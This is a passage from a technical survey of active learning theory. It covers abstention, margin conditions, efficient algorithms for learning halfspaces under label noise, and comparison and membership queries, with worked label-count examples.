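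This works because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers is wrong on each disputed item, so their average error there is ½ whatever the expert does. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, apply this to the agnostic setting. They show that counting each abstention as slightly less than half an error is enough to restore exponential savings wherever the noise-free version of the problem allows them. Abstention removes the need for extra labels to average out noise, but the learner still needs labels to search, so it still has to check the accounts in the fraud problem one by one.

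Zhu, in work with Robert Nowak, gives a computationally efficient method that needs no low-noise assumption. It estimates the probability that the expert answers 1, using ordinary regression, and keeps a range of plausible values for each item. With γ = 0.1, it handles three new essays as follows:

- If the range is 0.62 to 0.80, it predicts a pass and asks for no label.
- If the range is 0.45 to 0.58, it abstains and asks for no label, because the teacher is nearly undecided.
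- If the range is 0.42 to 0.75, it asks the teacher.

No essay then needs more than about 1/(2γ)² = 25 labels, plus the extra labels needed for confidence. Massart noise at β = 0.4 would require the same number, although the teacher's verdicts don't satisfy the Massart condition. Zhu also extends the approach to neural networks.

The saving depends on how one measures error. Each abstention counts as an error of ½ − γ, and the abstaining classifier is compared with the best classifier that must always answer. If the user later replaces each abstention with a coin flip, the essay classifier's excess error is γ², or 0.01 for γ = 0.1. Reducing this to 0.0001 requires γ = 0.01 and about 2,500 labels per question, so the number of labels again grows as 1/ε. The exponential saving therefore requires the error counted for each abstention to stay a fixed amount below ½ as ε shrinks.

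The penalty for abstaining also has to reflect what happens to the abstained items. With γ = 0.1, the classifier abstains on a fifth of the essays. If the teacher has to grade these herself, a batch of 10,000 essays gives her another 2,000 to grade, far more than the number of training labels saved. A fixed penalty of 0.4 makes sense if a wrong grade does more than twice as much harm as a referral.

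### Exact ties

The Tsybakov condition limits how many items can be close calls, and it counts exact ties among them. A common variant leaves exact ties out. This seems harmless, since a classifier loses nothing by choosing either answer when the expert is truly undecided. Slides by Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao give both versions for two labels with probabilities η₁ and η₂. The version that counts ties limits the share of items with |η₁ − η₂| < τ, and the variant limits only the share with 0 < |η₁ − η₂| < τ.

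Passive learners reach the same rates whether or not the margin condition ignores exact ties, but Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) prove in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that active learners do not. In their nonparametric setting, the learner has no fixed class and assumes only that the expert's label probabilities change smoothly from item to item. If the items are spread nearly evenly and the condition ignores exact ties, no active learner can improve on the passive rate.

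A learner needs many labels to tell an exact tie from a slight preference. Suppose it divides the items into 100 cells and has to find the better label in each. If the expert is clear about 90 cells, the learner settles those with few labels and concentrates on the other 10. If the expert is exactly undecided about 90 cells and slightly prefers one label in each of the other 10, only those 10 matter, but the learner has to test all 100 to find them. This is the fraud problem with noisy answers, and spreading the labels evenly does about as well as any other plan.

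Ties are a bigger concern when there are more than two labels. A teacher grading from A to E may be quite sure that an essay is not an A or an E and still be evenly split between B and C. *Regimes of No Gain in Multi-class Active Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Kpotufe, 2024) extends the result to this setting, where whether any active learner can beat the passive rate depends on whether each item has a unique best label.

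Other work on many labels does find gains. Ndjia Njike and Siebert prove benefits for an algorithm that infers labels from an item's nearest neighbours in *Multi-class classification in nonparametric active learning*. *Nonparametric active learning for cost-sensitive classification* (2023), which allows some mistakes to count more than others, shows that the gain over passive learning depends on the probability of the decision boundary, the region where the best label changes. The pass/fail teacher's boundary is a single point with zero probability, but if a teacher is evenly split between B and C on a third of all essays, the boundary includes that whole third.

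## Algorithms for halfspaces that run in polynomial time

The label counts so far do not account for computing time. Most of the algorithms that achieve them keep track of every remaining classifier or repeatedly look for the classifier with the fewest mistakes on noisy labels. Neither is practical for halfspaces. Hyperplanes through the origin can split 1,000 items in 10 dimensions in about 5 × 10²¹ ways, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 170,000 years. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the number of items and dimensions) unless P = NP.

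Without noise, each label gives a linear inequality that the correct halfspace must satisfy, and linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that satisfies them all. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle noisy labels.

Nearly all of these algorithms learn homogeneous halfspaces, whose hyperplane passes through the origin. Such a classifier is fully described by a unit vector w perpendicular to the hyperplane. It labels an item x as 1 if w·x is positive, and |w·x| is the distance from x to the hyperplane.

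### Refitting inside a narrow band

Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007), in *Margin Based Active Learning*, proposed asking only about items close to the current hyperplane. In the noise-free case, the method works as follows:

1. The learner requests labels for a batch of random items, with a batch size proportional to the dimension d, and finds a halfspace that fits them.
2. It draws new items, discards those farther than b from the current hyperplane, and requests labels for the rest until it has another batch.
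3. It finds a halfspace that fits all the labels so far.
4. It halves b and returns to step 2, for about log₂(1/ε) rounds in total.

Each round halves the error rate. Suppose the items have a standard Gaussian distribution and the current classifier is wrong on 1% of them. For this distribution, the error rate is the angle between the current and correct vectors divided by π, so the angle is about 0.031 radians. The classifier's mistakes all lie in the wedge between the two hyperplanes. An item at distance t from the current hyperplane can be in the wedge only if it is at least about t/0.031 from where the hyperplanes cross. If t is four times the angle, the item must be at least about 4 units from the crossing, and only about one item in 30,000 is that far out on the relevant side.

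A band that extends four times the angle on each side therefore contains nearly all the mistakes. It holds 10% of the items, and the current classifier is wrong on 10% of those. To halve the overall error rate, the new classifier can be wrong on at most about 4.5% of the band. Learning such a classifier takes a number of labels proportional to d. In the next round the angle and the band are half as large, and the classifier is again wrong on 10% of the band, so the task is no harder.

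The width of the band has to shrink in proportion to the angle. If the band is ten times as wide, it contains 79% of the items, but the classifier gets only about one in 80 of them wrong, so selection saves almost nothing. If the band extends only a quarter of the angle on each side, 72% of the mistakes lie outside it, where the learner never requests labels.

The angle after k rounds is proportional to 2^(−k), and the band's width should be too when a typical coordinate has size 1. On a sphere of radius 1, a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, so the same band has width proportional to 2^(−k)/√d.

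Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, extended the analysis from evenly spread items to every isotropic log-concave distribution. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as with a Gaussian or an even spread over any convex body, and isotropic if it has mean zero and the same unit variance in every direction. The tails of such a distribution fall off at least exponentially, so items far out in the wedge are rare. Up to a constant factor, the method needs

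(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε)

labels, and every active learner needs at least about d·log(1/ε).

Methods that query the whole region of disagreement have a larger label bound than the band method by a factor of θ, the disagreement coefficient, which grows as √d when the items are spread evenly over a sphere (Zhang 2017, *Active Learning in the PAC Setting*). For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, random labelling takes 100,000 labels, querying the whole region takes 10,000 and the band method takes 1,000.

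Balcan and Long show that the band method works with a pool of about d/ε unlabelled items, roughly the number of labelled items a passive learner needs.

### Hinge loss in the band

With noisy labels, usually no halfspace fits the whole batch. Balcan and Long also prove good label bounds under Massart and Tsybakov noise, but in those cases their learner has to find the halfspace with the fewest mistakes in the band, which is again a computationally hard search.

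The hinge loss is a common substitute for counting mistakes, and it is a convex function that computers can minimise quickly. The loss is zero for an item on the correct side of the hyperplane and at least τ away from it. Nearer the hyperplane, the loss rises linearly, reaching 1 at the hyperplane and 1 + t/τ at distance t on the wrong side.

Unlike a count of mistakes, the hinge loss grows with a mistake's distance from the hyperplane. With τ = 1, a wrong label 3 units away has a loss of 4, which is more than the combined loss of three mistakes at a distance of 0.1. An adversary who flips a few labels on distant items can therefore move the hyperplane a long way. Minimising the hinge loss over all items tolerates a noise rate of only about ε²/√d, which is one label in 100,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

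Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, minimise the hinge loss only inside a band around the current hyperplane. In each round, their algorithm discards the old labels, requests new ones inside a narrower band, and looks for the best vector among those close to the current one. It sets the scale of the hinge loss, τ, in proportion to the band's width, so that the loss stays sensitive to small changes in the hyperplane. Each round uses a number of labels proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors.

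This algorithm tolerates adversarial label noise at any rate up to a constant times ε. The constant matters because the adversary can put all the wrong labels in the band. In the Gaussian example, the band for an error rate of 1% holds 10% of the items. If the adversary flips 0.1% of all labels, at most 1% of the labels in the band are wrong. If the adversary flips 2% of all labels, up to 20% of the labels in the band can be wrong, which is twice the number of mistakes the learner is trying to find.

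Awasthi and colleagues also handle malicious noise, where the adversary can replace the items as well as the labels. One mislabelled item very far from the origin can dominate the loss even if it lies in the band. Before each refit, their algorithm therefore weights the items so that the weighted items don't have a suspiciously large spread in any direction near the current vector. It then minimises the weighted loss. This version also tolerates a noise rate of up to a constant times ε. No learner can do much better, since a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) makes the task impossible.

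### Small corrections under Massart noise

If the expert errs at random on 10% of items, the last guarantee only bounds the error rate by some multiple of 10%. Under Massart noise, the learner should be able to get within any ε of the best classifier. Awasthi, Balcan and others showed in 2015 that localised hinge loss achieves this for evenly spread items, but only if the expert errs on no more than a few labels in a million. A year later they extended the result to any β below one half by fitting polynomials in the band. The number of labels this takes is d to a power proportional to 1/(1 − 2β)⁴, which is 2.4 for β = 0.1 and 625 for β = 0.4.

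Much simpler algorithms need far fewer labels. The perceptron goes through labelled items one at a time and adjusts its vector after each mistake. In 2017, Yan and Zhang designed an active version that needs about d/(1 − 2β)² labels. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the result holds only for items spread evenly over a sphere.

*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches the same label count for a much wider family of distributions. The algorithm repeatedly draws an item from the band around its current vector and requests the label. It adds a small multiple of the item to the vector if the label is 1 and subtracts that multiple if the label is 0, whether or not the current vector predicted the label correctly. At the end of each round it averages the vectors, which brings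 it four times closer to the correct vector, and the next round uses a narrower band.

This works because the expert is right more often than not. If the expert errs on an item with probability β, the average correction points towards the correct vector with a strength of 1 − 2β times the item's distance from the correct hyperplane. The correction hardly lengthens the current vector, because items in the band are almost perpendicular to it. So the vector turns towards the correct one until the two hyperplanes nearly coincide, when the items in the band are close to both and the average correction is small. Noise weakens the average correction but not the random variation, so the label count again grows with 1/(1 − 2β)².

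With these corrections, the algorithm can't distinguish the correct vector from its opposite, which defines the same hyperplane but reverses every label. It therefore begins with several independent trials (44 for 95% confidence), tests the resulting vectors on random items, and continues with the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

### Tsybakov noise near the boundary

Under Tsybakov noise, the labels in a narrow band around the decision boundary can be nearly fair coin tosses. The analysis of localised hinge loss then no longer applies, because it requires the error rate inside the band to be at most a small constant, and even the best classifier may not achieve that.

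Zhang and Li's corrections still work because they only need to move the hypothesis slightly in the right direction on average. For α above ½, their bound is d/ε^((2−2α)/(2α−1)) labels, up to logarithmic factors. If the expert also becomes steadily more reliable with distance from the boundary, the bound falls to d/ε^((2−2α)/α) and holds for every α.

*Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Li and Zhang, 2023) extends the range to α above ⅓ with a smooth, non-convex loss. Such losses are usually hard to minimise, but Li and Zhang prove that any vector at which the loss is nearly flat is close to the correct vector or its opposite. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, finds such a vector. Only items near the hyperplane affect that direction much, so the algorithm requests a label at only a small fraction of its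 steps.

These bounds are far from what is statistically possible. For α = ¾ and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts per dimension are:

- 10 for the best active learner with unlimited computing time,
- 22 for Zhang and Li's algorithm if the expert's reliability rises steadily with distance,
- 100 for the same algorithm in general,
- about 320 for the best passive learner with unlimited computing time,
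- about 400,000 for Li and Zhang's algorithm.

Li and Zhang's bound improves on passive learners that run in polynomial time, whose known bounds are (d/ε) to a power of order 1/α with an unspecified constant. It does not beat the best passive rate for any α below 1. Zhang and Li's general bound beats that rate only for α above about 0.72, and the bound for steadily rising reliability does so above about 0.59.

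Part of the gap comes from the proofs. Zhang and Li show that the angle is at most about ε and conclude from this that the excess error is also at most about ε. Locating the boundary to that precision takes many more labels than achieving a low excess error.

### The methods compared

The label counts in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors in d and 1/δ. Where a count includes a power of 1/ε, it also omits logarithmic factors in 1/ε. "Well-behaved" is the condition used by Zhang and Li. It requires that the items' projection onto any plane have a density that is bounded above everywhere, is bounded below near the origin, and has exponentially decaying tails. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy it.

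| Method | Tolerated noise | Distribution | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band with linear programming (Balcan and Long) | none | isotropic log-concave | d·log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Band with fewest mistakes (Balcan and Long) | Massart | isotropic log-concave | d·log(1/ε)/(1 − 2β)² | no polynomial method known |
| Band with fewest mistakes (Balcan and Long) | Tsybakov | isotropic log-concave | d/ε^(2−2α) | no polynomial method known |
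| Localised hinge loss (Awasthi and colleagues) | adversarial or malicious, up to a constant times ε | isotropic log-concave | d², times powers of log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Polynomials in the band (2016) | Massart | isotropic log-concave | d^(O(1/(1−2β)⁴))·log(1/ε) | polynomial for fixed β |
| Active perceptron (2017) | Massart | even on a sphere | d/(1 − 2β)², times powers of log(1/ε) | polynomial |
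| Corrections in the band (Zhang and Li) | Massart | well-behaved | d/(1 − 2β)², times powers of log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Corrections in the band (Zhang and Li) | Tsybakov, α > ½ | well-behaved | d/ε^((2−2α)/(2α−1)) | polynomial |
| Non-convex loss (Li and Zhang) | Tsybakov, α > ⅓ | well-behaved | d/ε^((8−6α)/(3α−1)) | polynomial |

### Where computation is the obstacle

For homogeneous halfspaces with Massart noise and a well-behaved item distribution, polynomial-time algorithms essentially match the best label complexity achievable without a limit on computation. Under Tsybakov noise, the known polynomial-time algorithms need far more labels than that optimum, and Li and Zhang leave open whether better algorithms can close the gap.

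Under adversarial noise, there is evidence that fast algorithms cannot always match the error rate that the labels allow. The polynomial-time methods reach an error rate of a constant times ν, plus ε. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) cites lower bounds showing that reaching ν + ε takes time of about d^poly(1/ε), even for Gaussian items. These bounds are for passive learners, but the problem stays hard for learners that can ask about any point if they have to return a halfspace. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a modest number of labels may therefore determine a classifier with an 11% error rate that no fast algorithm can find. Daniely (2015) gives an intermediate result for evenly spread items, a passive learner that gets within any fixed factor above 1 of ν in polynomial time.

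Without any assumption on the distribution, learning is computationally hard even under Massart noise. Zhang and Li describe a passive algorithm from 2019 that reaches an error rate of β + ε in polynomial time on any distribution. This guarantee is weak if the expert is unreliable only on rare items. If an expert errs on 40% of one unusual kind of invoice and never elsewhere, ν may be 1%, but β is 40%, so the algorithm guarantees only an error rate of 40% + ε. Any statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through estimated averages, needs more than polynomially many steps to get close to ν. Most known learning methods are of this type.

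### Where the assumptions fail

Heavy tails weaken the argument for a narrow band. If items far from the origin are common, many of the classifier's mistakes lie far from its hyperplane, where the learner doesn't request labels. Zhang and Li's condition excludes such distributions, and they leave open whether their analysis extends to a heavier-tailed family called s-concave distributions.

A learner can estimate the mean and variances from its unlabelled pool and rescale the items, but it can't easily check that every projection is well-behaved. Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption*, argue that real data are rarely close to evenly spread. They offer an efficient pool-based algorithm that instead assumes a large margin, meaning a wide gap between the two classes. This assumption is more plausible for some data, but it excludes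 problems with many borderline items.

Halfspaces that don't pass through the origin are harder to handle. In practice, learners usually give every item an extra coordinate equal to 1, so that a hyperplane through the origin in the larger space can represent any halfspace in the original one. But this moves all the items onto a plane one unit above the origin, as in the earlier example of the raised circle, and the new distribution is no longer well-behaved. The difficulty isn't only computational, since Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that pool-based learners save almost no labels on such halfspaces under Gaussian data unless the pool size is exponential in a power of d.

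Fast learners for these halfspaces also have weaker guarantees when labels are noisy. Suppose the smaller side holds 5% of the items and the expert flips 10% of labels at random. The best halfspace then has error ν = 10%, and a classifier that gives every item the majority label has error 14%. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) points out that a guarantee of error at most a constant times ν can allow this useless classifier.

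The same paper reports that the closest earlier algorithms for general halfspaces all assume Gaussian items, and that the running time of the one for Massart noise is about d raised to a power proportional to log(1/p), where p is the larger of ε and the probability of the smaller side. The paper's own passive learner runs in polynomial time for certain regular patterns of noise and needs about d/p samples to find the direction of the hyperplane.

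Restricting the class can help when assumptions about the distribution may not hold. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) studies a learner that must correctly label every item in an arbitrary pool and can request labels only for those items. For general halfspaces, the number of labels it needs may grow in proportion to the pool, by the argument with points on a circle. The paper avoids this by limiting the directions the hyperplane may face. The standard example is a decision stump, a cut-off on a single measurement such as blood pressure. If the learner knows which measurement matters, the problem is the same as the threshold example.

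## Asking experts for more than a label

A learner that can only request labels may have to check nearly every item. This can happen when the items are 1,000 points on a circle and a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Experts can often answer other questions, such as which of two items is closer to the boundary, and some of these questions remove the need to check so many items.

### Comparing two items

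Many classifiers give each item a score f(x) and label it 1 if the score is positive. For a halfspace, the score is w·x + b. A comparison query asks the expert which of two items has the higher score. If both items have the same label, the answer also shows which is closer to the boundary. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diner who says which of two restaurants she liked more. Preference labels used to train reward models have the same form.

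On the circle, the score rises to a single peak and falls to a single low point. If the line cuts off just one point, that point has the highest score. Comparing two neighbours shows which way the score rises, even when every label so far is 0. If the points are evenly spaced, about 10 comparisons find the highest-scoring of the 1,000, and one label then shows whether the line cuts it off.

Kane and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any set of points in the plane:

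1. The learner draws 30 unlabelled items and requests their labels.
2. Among the items labelled 1, it uses comparisons to find the one closest to the boundary, q.
3. It draws the outline of the items labelled 1 (the shape of a rubber band stretched around them) and takes q's two neighbours on it, p and r.
4. It infers the label 1 for every item in the wedge that has its corner at q and its sides running through p and r.
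5. It does the same for the items labelled 0, then repeats the procedure on the items that still have no label.

The inference in step 4 is always correct. Any item x in the wedge can be written as q + a(p − q) + c(r − q), where a and c are not negative. Its score is therefore f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + c(f(r) − f(q)). The learner knows from the comparisons, without finding out any of the scores, that p and r score at least as high as q. So x also scores at least as high as q, whose score is positive.

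### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues measure the power of such inferences with the inference dimension, the smallest number k such that, in any set of k items and whichever classifier in the class is correct, at least one item's label can be inferred from the answers about the other k − 1. If the learner may only request labels, a set in which no item's label can be inferred from the others is a star, so the inference dimension is the star number plus one.

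For half-planes with comparisons, the inference dimension is 5. An upper bound of 7 is easier to show. Among seven items, at least four have the same label. Seen from the one of these four closest to the boundary, the other three lie within a half circle of directions. One of the three therefore lies in a direction between the other two, and the wedge argument gives its label.

When the inference dimension is small, a few answers determine most of the pool's labels. Suppose a learner has 20 random items in the plane. As long as at least five remain, answers about the others determine the label of one of them. The learner can set that item aside and repeat until four remain, so at least 16 of the 20 labels follow from answers about the other 19 items. Since a new item could equally well have been any of the 20, a learner that has asked everything about 19 random items can infer a new item's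 label at least 80% of the time.

In each round, the learner requests labels for 19 items and sorts them with at most 64 comparisons. With a pool of 3,000, about 20 items on average still have unknown labels after three rounds, and the learner can request those directly. This takes about 270 questions in total, instead of 3,000. A pool of three million takes about 600.

For any class with inference dimension k, Kane and colleagues prove that a number of questions proportional to k·log k·log n is enough to label n items, and that some sets of k items need a number proportional to k. The number of questions needed to learn to within an error of ε therefore grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite and with 1/ε if it is infinite. With comparisons, the inference dimension of half-planes is finite, so the savings are exponential on every distribution.

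### Three or more dimensions

In three dimensions the inference dimension is infinite. Kane and colleagues construct n points such that a plane can cut off any one of them without changing the order of the others' scores. A comparison then gives no information about any point it doesn't include. Each comparison includes only two points, so the learner needs at least about n/2 questions.

Either of two conditions excludes this construction:

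- **Short descriptions.** If each item takes at most B bits to write down, the learner needs about B·log n questions, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose each item is a form with N yes-or-no answers and the learner has to label all 2^N possible forms. With labels alone, the number of questions grows exponentially in N, but with comparisons it grows only as N²·log N. For N = 20 there are about a million forms, and N² is 400. Kane and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can do this in a reasonable time.
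- **A margin.** If no item is closer to the boundary than γ or farther from the origin than ρ, about d·log(ρ/γ)·log n questions are enough. The margin can be tiny, because cutting it from a thousandth of ρ to a millionth only doubles this number. But a wide margin isn't enough in high dimensions, where n points can still require a number of questions proportional to n.

*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) instead makes assumptions about the distribution. When the expert compares x with x′, the offset b cancels out and the answer is the sign of w·(x − x′), which is the label that a parallel hyperplane through the origin would give to x − x′. The learner can therefore find the hyperplane's direction from comparisons and its offset from label queries along that direction. The paper adapts Balcan and Long's band method in this way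 to learn any halfspace on a log-concave distribution with about (d + log(1/δ))·log(1/ε) questions. The learner has to know the distribution exactly unless it is isotropic.

This saving requires both comparisons and the ability to choose which questions to ask. If the items are spread evenly over a ball, a learner that uses only labels needs at least about (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) of them, even if it can ask about any point in the ball. The exponent is 1/3 in the plane and 0.82 in ten dimensions. A learner that gets both labels and comparisons, but only for random items, needs about 1/ε items.

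Comparisons help even more if the learner must never be wrong but may answer "don't know" on a share ε of items. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, a learner that uses only labels needs at least a billion of them, while a few hundred questions are enough if it can also ask for comparisons.

### Unreliable comparisons

One wrong comparison can make the wedge argument label many items incorrectly. Repeating the question doesn't help if the expert always gives the same answer. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) instead sort a larger set of items into the order that contradicts the fewest answers. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel proved that, with high probability, every item in this order is off from its true position by a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The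 learner can therefore trust the order of two items that are far apart in the list, and it draws inferences only from such pairs.

Under Massart noise in both labels and comparisons, the number of questions still grows only with powers of log(1/ε). The bound also contains the factor 1/(½ − β)^10, which is about 9,500 for β = 0.1 and about a million for β = 0.25. The theorem shows that exponential savings are still possible under this noise, but its bound is too large to be a usable estimate of the number of questions.

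Under Tsybakov noise, comparing two items with similar scores gives a nearly random answer. Hopkins and colleagues prove that for α = ½, as with the essay teacher, learning half-planes takes at least about 1/ε questions, the same rate as with labels alone. They conclude that comparisons help mainly with reliability here, because the learner can abstain and, with high probability, make no errors on the items it labels.

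All these totals count a comparison the same as a label. Kane and colleagues contrast their work with a method by Xu and others that uses few labels but possibly more than 1/ε comparisons. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much effort a comparison takes. For example, sorting 3,000 items takes about 30,000 comparisons, after which a binary search needs 12 labels. This saves effort over labelling all 3,000 items only if a comparison takes less than about a tenth of the effort of a label.

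### Questions about constructed points

Membership queries let a learner ask for the label of any point, including points outside the pool. For half-planes, this removes the search for a rare label. Suppose a line cuts off one of 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1. The same line cuts a concentric circle of radius 100 almost in half, so nearly any two opposite points on the large circle have different labels. Two binary searches of about 26 questions each, one along each arc between those points, locate the line precisely enough for an error rate of 0.1%.

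Finding the label of every item in a finite set under an unknown halfspace is called point location. The name comes from an equivalent geometry problem, in which each item becomes a hyperplane, the unknown halfspace becomes a point, and the task is to find which cell between the hyperplanes contains the point. Halfspaces can label n items in up to about n^d ways, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so any method needs at least about d·log n questions. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that comes close, with a number of questions proportional to d·log²d·log(n/δ). The best earlier method needed about d²·log n. To learn a halfspace on any distribution, the learner draws a random sample large enough for passive learning and labels it this way, which takes about d·log²d·log(d/(εδ)) questions.

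The method measures scores relative to a reference point u with a positive score. For a direction v, the label of v − t·u shows whether v's score is more than t times u's, so a binary search over t estimates the ratio of the two scores. The learner repeats this for d perpendicular directions. Every item is a weighted sum of them, so the learner can estimate every item's score and infer its label unless the estimate is close to zero.

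Items near the hyperplane are difficult to label. Stretching the space changes the scores' relative sizes but not the labels, so the learner first stretches it until the items are spread about equally in all directions. For some number k between 1 and d, about k dimensions then contain large scores for at least a share k/d of the items, and the learner can label those items with about k questions. With d = 100 and k = 10, for example, about ten questions label a tenth of the items, ignoring logarithms. The learner then repeats the procedure on the rest. Labelling a fixed share of the items therefore takes about d questions, whatever k is.

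### Gaussian data and a small class

Membership queries also help on ordinary data. Diakonikolas and colleagues study Gaussian items in d dimensions, labeled by a halfspace whose smaller side has probability p. They prove that a learner with a pool of m items needs at least d/(p·log m) labels, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its error below p/2. Squaring the size of the pool only halves this bound.

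Random points in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The learner needs about 1/p labels to find one item from the small class. Almost nothing else in the pool lies in a similar direction, so finding the second item takes about 1/p more labels. The average of these items points clearly towards the small side only once the learner has found about d of them.

A learner with membership queries needs only one search. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε) queries, where polylog is a power of the logarithm. This bound adds 1/p and d instead of multiplying them. With d = 1,000 and p = 0.001, ignoring all logarithms, the learner needs about 2,000 queries instead of a million.

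Asking about points far from the data, as on the large circle, would also remove the 1/p term, but only if the expert's answers there are reliable. Almost all Gaussian items in d dimensions lie about √d from the origin, so noise on an exponentially small share of the distribution can make every answer far from that distance useless. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the learner then needs about 1/p queries. The 1/p term disappears if the learner starts with a few random examples from the small class.

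### Which classes gain

Wang and Dughmi ask which classes a learner can learn from a perfect expert with about log(1/ε) membership queries, whatever the distribution. For pool-based learning, the answer is the classes with a finite star number. No similar criterion is known for membership queries.

Wang and Dughmi show that a version of the teaching dimension in which the teacher may also use constructed points doesn't determine how many queries a learner needs. They give a class of functions with four straight pieces in which two well-chosen points always settle the labels of any finite set, yet every learner needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε. The teacher can pick the two points because it already knows the function, but a learner can't find them quickly.

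Wang and Dughmi propose the synthesized halving dimension, which is the number of queries, chosen in advance, needed to always rule out at least half of the remaining ways to label a finite set. If this number stays constant as the set grows, a logarithmic number of queries is enough to learn the class. They conjecture that the converse is also true for infinite classes, but they have proved it only for classes that can be learned with at most a constant number of queries more than log₂ m, the minimum they consider for m items.

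A learner can learn a finite class quickly without eliminating half of the possible rules early on. In one example, the correct rule marks a single leaf among 10 trees with 1,024 leaves each. The learner can find that leaf in 20 queries by asking about each tree in turn and then about each binary digit of the leaf's number. But it needs at least about five queries before it can be sure of eliminating half of the rules.

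### When a constructed item means nothing

The main practical objection to membership queries is that an expert may not be able to answer them. For example, the midpoint of two photographs is a blur, and an expert may be unable to say whether half of one essay plus half of another should pass. Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang reported in 1992 that learning from membership queries can work poorly when a human answers them. Kane and colleagues suggest this is because realistic items may occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible items, and points outside it look like noise to a person.

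The objection is weaker when an experiment provides the answer. For example, a chemist can mix two substances in any proportion and record whether they react. The objection is strongest for point location, where the queries are about sums of many items with precisely chosen weights.

Comparisons are one way to avoid asking experts about artificial items. For halfspaces, comparing x with x′ gives the same information as a membership query about x − x′, but the expert sees only two real items. Other researchers allow queries only in a small neighbourhood of real items. Kane and colleagues also suggest using a generative model, such as one for realistic images, to turn the point the learner chooses into a natural-looking item. This gives the learner many plausible questions to ask, but the guarantees for halfspaces apply only if the expert's rule is also simple as a function of the model's inputs.

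### Using the pool instead

A sufficiently large pool contains a real item close to almost any point the learner might construct. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when this is good enough for a perfect expert. For hyperplanes through the origin, only an item's direction matters. Sharma assumes that

- no hyperplane through the origin has positive probability, and
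- every region of directions, taken together with its mirror image, has positive probability.

A pool-based learner then needs only about d·log³d·log(d/(εδ)) labels for any data distribution. The same bound holds for hyperplanes that do not pass through the origin if the data can fall anywhere in space and every hyperplane has probability zero, as with Gaussian data.

The learner runs a version of the point location algorithm but replaces each constructed point with a pool item in nearly the same direction. The replacement gives a wrong answer only if the boundary passes between the two. The learner uses unlabelled data to work out how close the match has to be. Sharma modified the algorithm to tolerate wrong answers for points very near the boundary.

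If either assumption fails, some distributions require about 1/ε labels no matter how large the pool is, while membership queries need only about log(1/ε). The raised circle from the splitting index example violates the second assumption because its items cover only a thin ring of directions.

Sharma's method needs a pool of unlabelled data that grows exponentially with the dimension, even when items are spread evenly over a sphere. In three dimensions, about one item in 66 on such a sphere is within 10 degrees of a given direction or its opposite. In ten dimensions it is about one in 27 million, and the learner often needs a much closer match than 10 degrees. In three or more dimensions, no pool size fixed in advance works for every distribution that meets the two assumptions, because for any size some such distribution still requires about 1/ε labels.

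Sharma also finds how heavy the tails can get before the number of labels grows faster. In the s-concave family, more negative values of s allow heavier tails. For isotropic distributions in three dimensions, with a pool size fixed in advance for the family, the number of labels grows only with powers of log(1/ε) if s is above −1/4. It grows as about 1/ε^(1/3) if s is between −1/3 and −1/4, and as 1/ε if s is −1/3 or below.

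### Simpler rules for real items

If the expert's rule is simple enough, real items are sufficient and the pool doesn't have to be large. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* studies the case where the hyperplane can face only D known directions. A simple learner runs a separate binary search along each direction, which takes about D·log n labels for n items. The paper's algorithm searches all directions at once. Each small group of questions either rules out a direction or removes a fixed share of the items, so it needs about D + log n labels. For a cut-off on one of 100 measurements and a million items, that is about 120 labels instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. No method can do much better.

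*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to rules that divide items into k boxes, each with its own label. Once the learner has seen several items with the same label, everything in the smallest box around them must have that label too, so no odd item can lie among them. For n items with d measurements each, the learner needs about k·d·log(n/(kd)) labels, which is about 580 for four boxes, ten measurements and a million items. It can achieve this by requesting labels for random items whose labels it can't yet infer.

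For a decision tree with a fixed number of leaves, each with a different label, the count falls to about d + log n. But if two leaves of a two-level tree share a label, a single odd item can again be hard to find, and the learner may need to check all n items.

### Search and region queries

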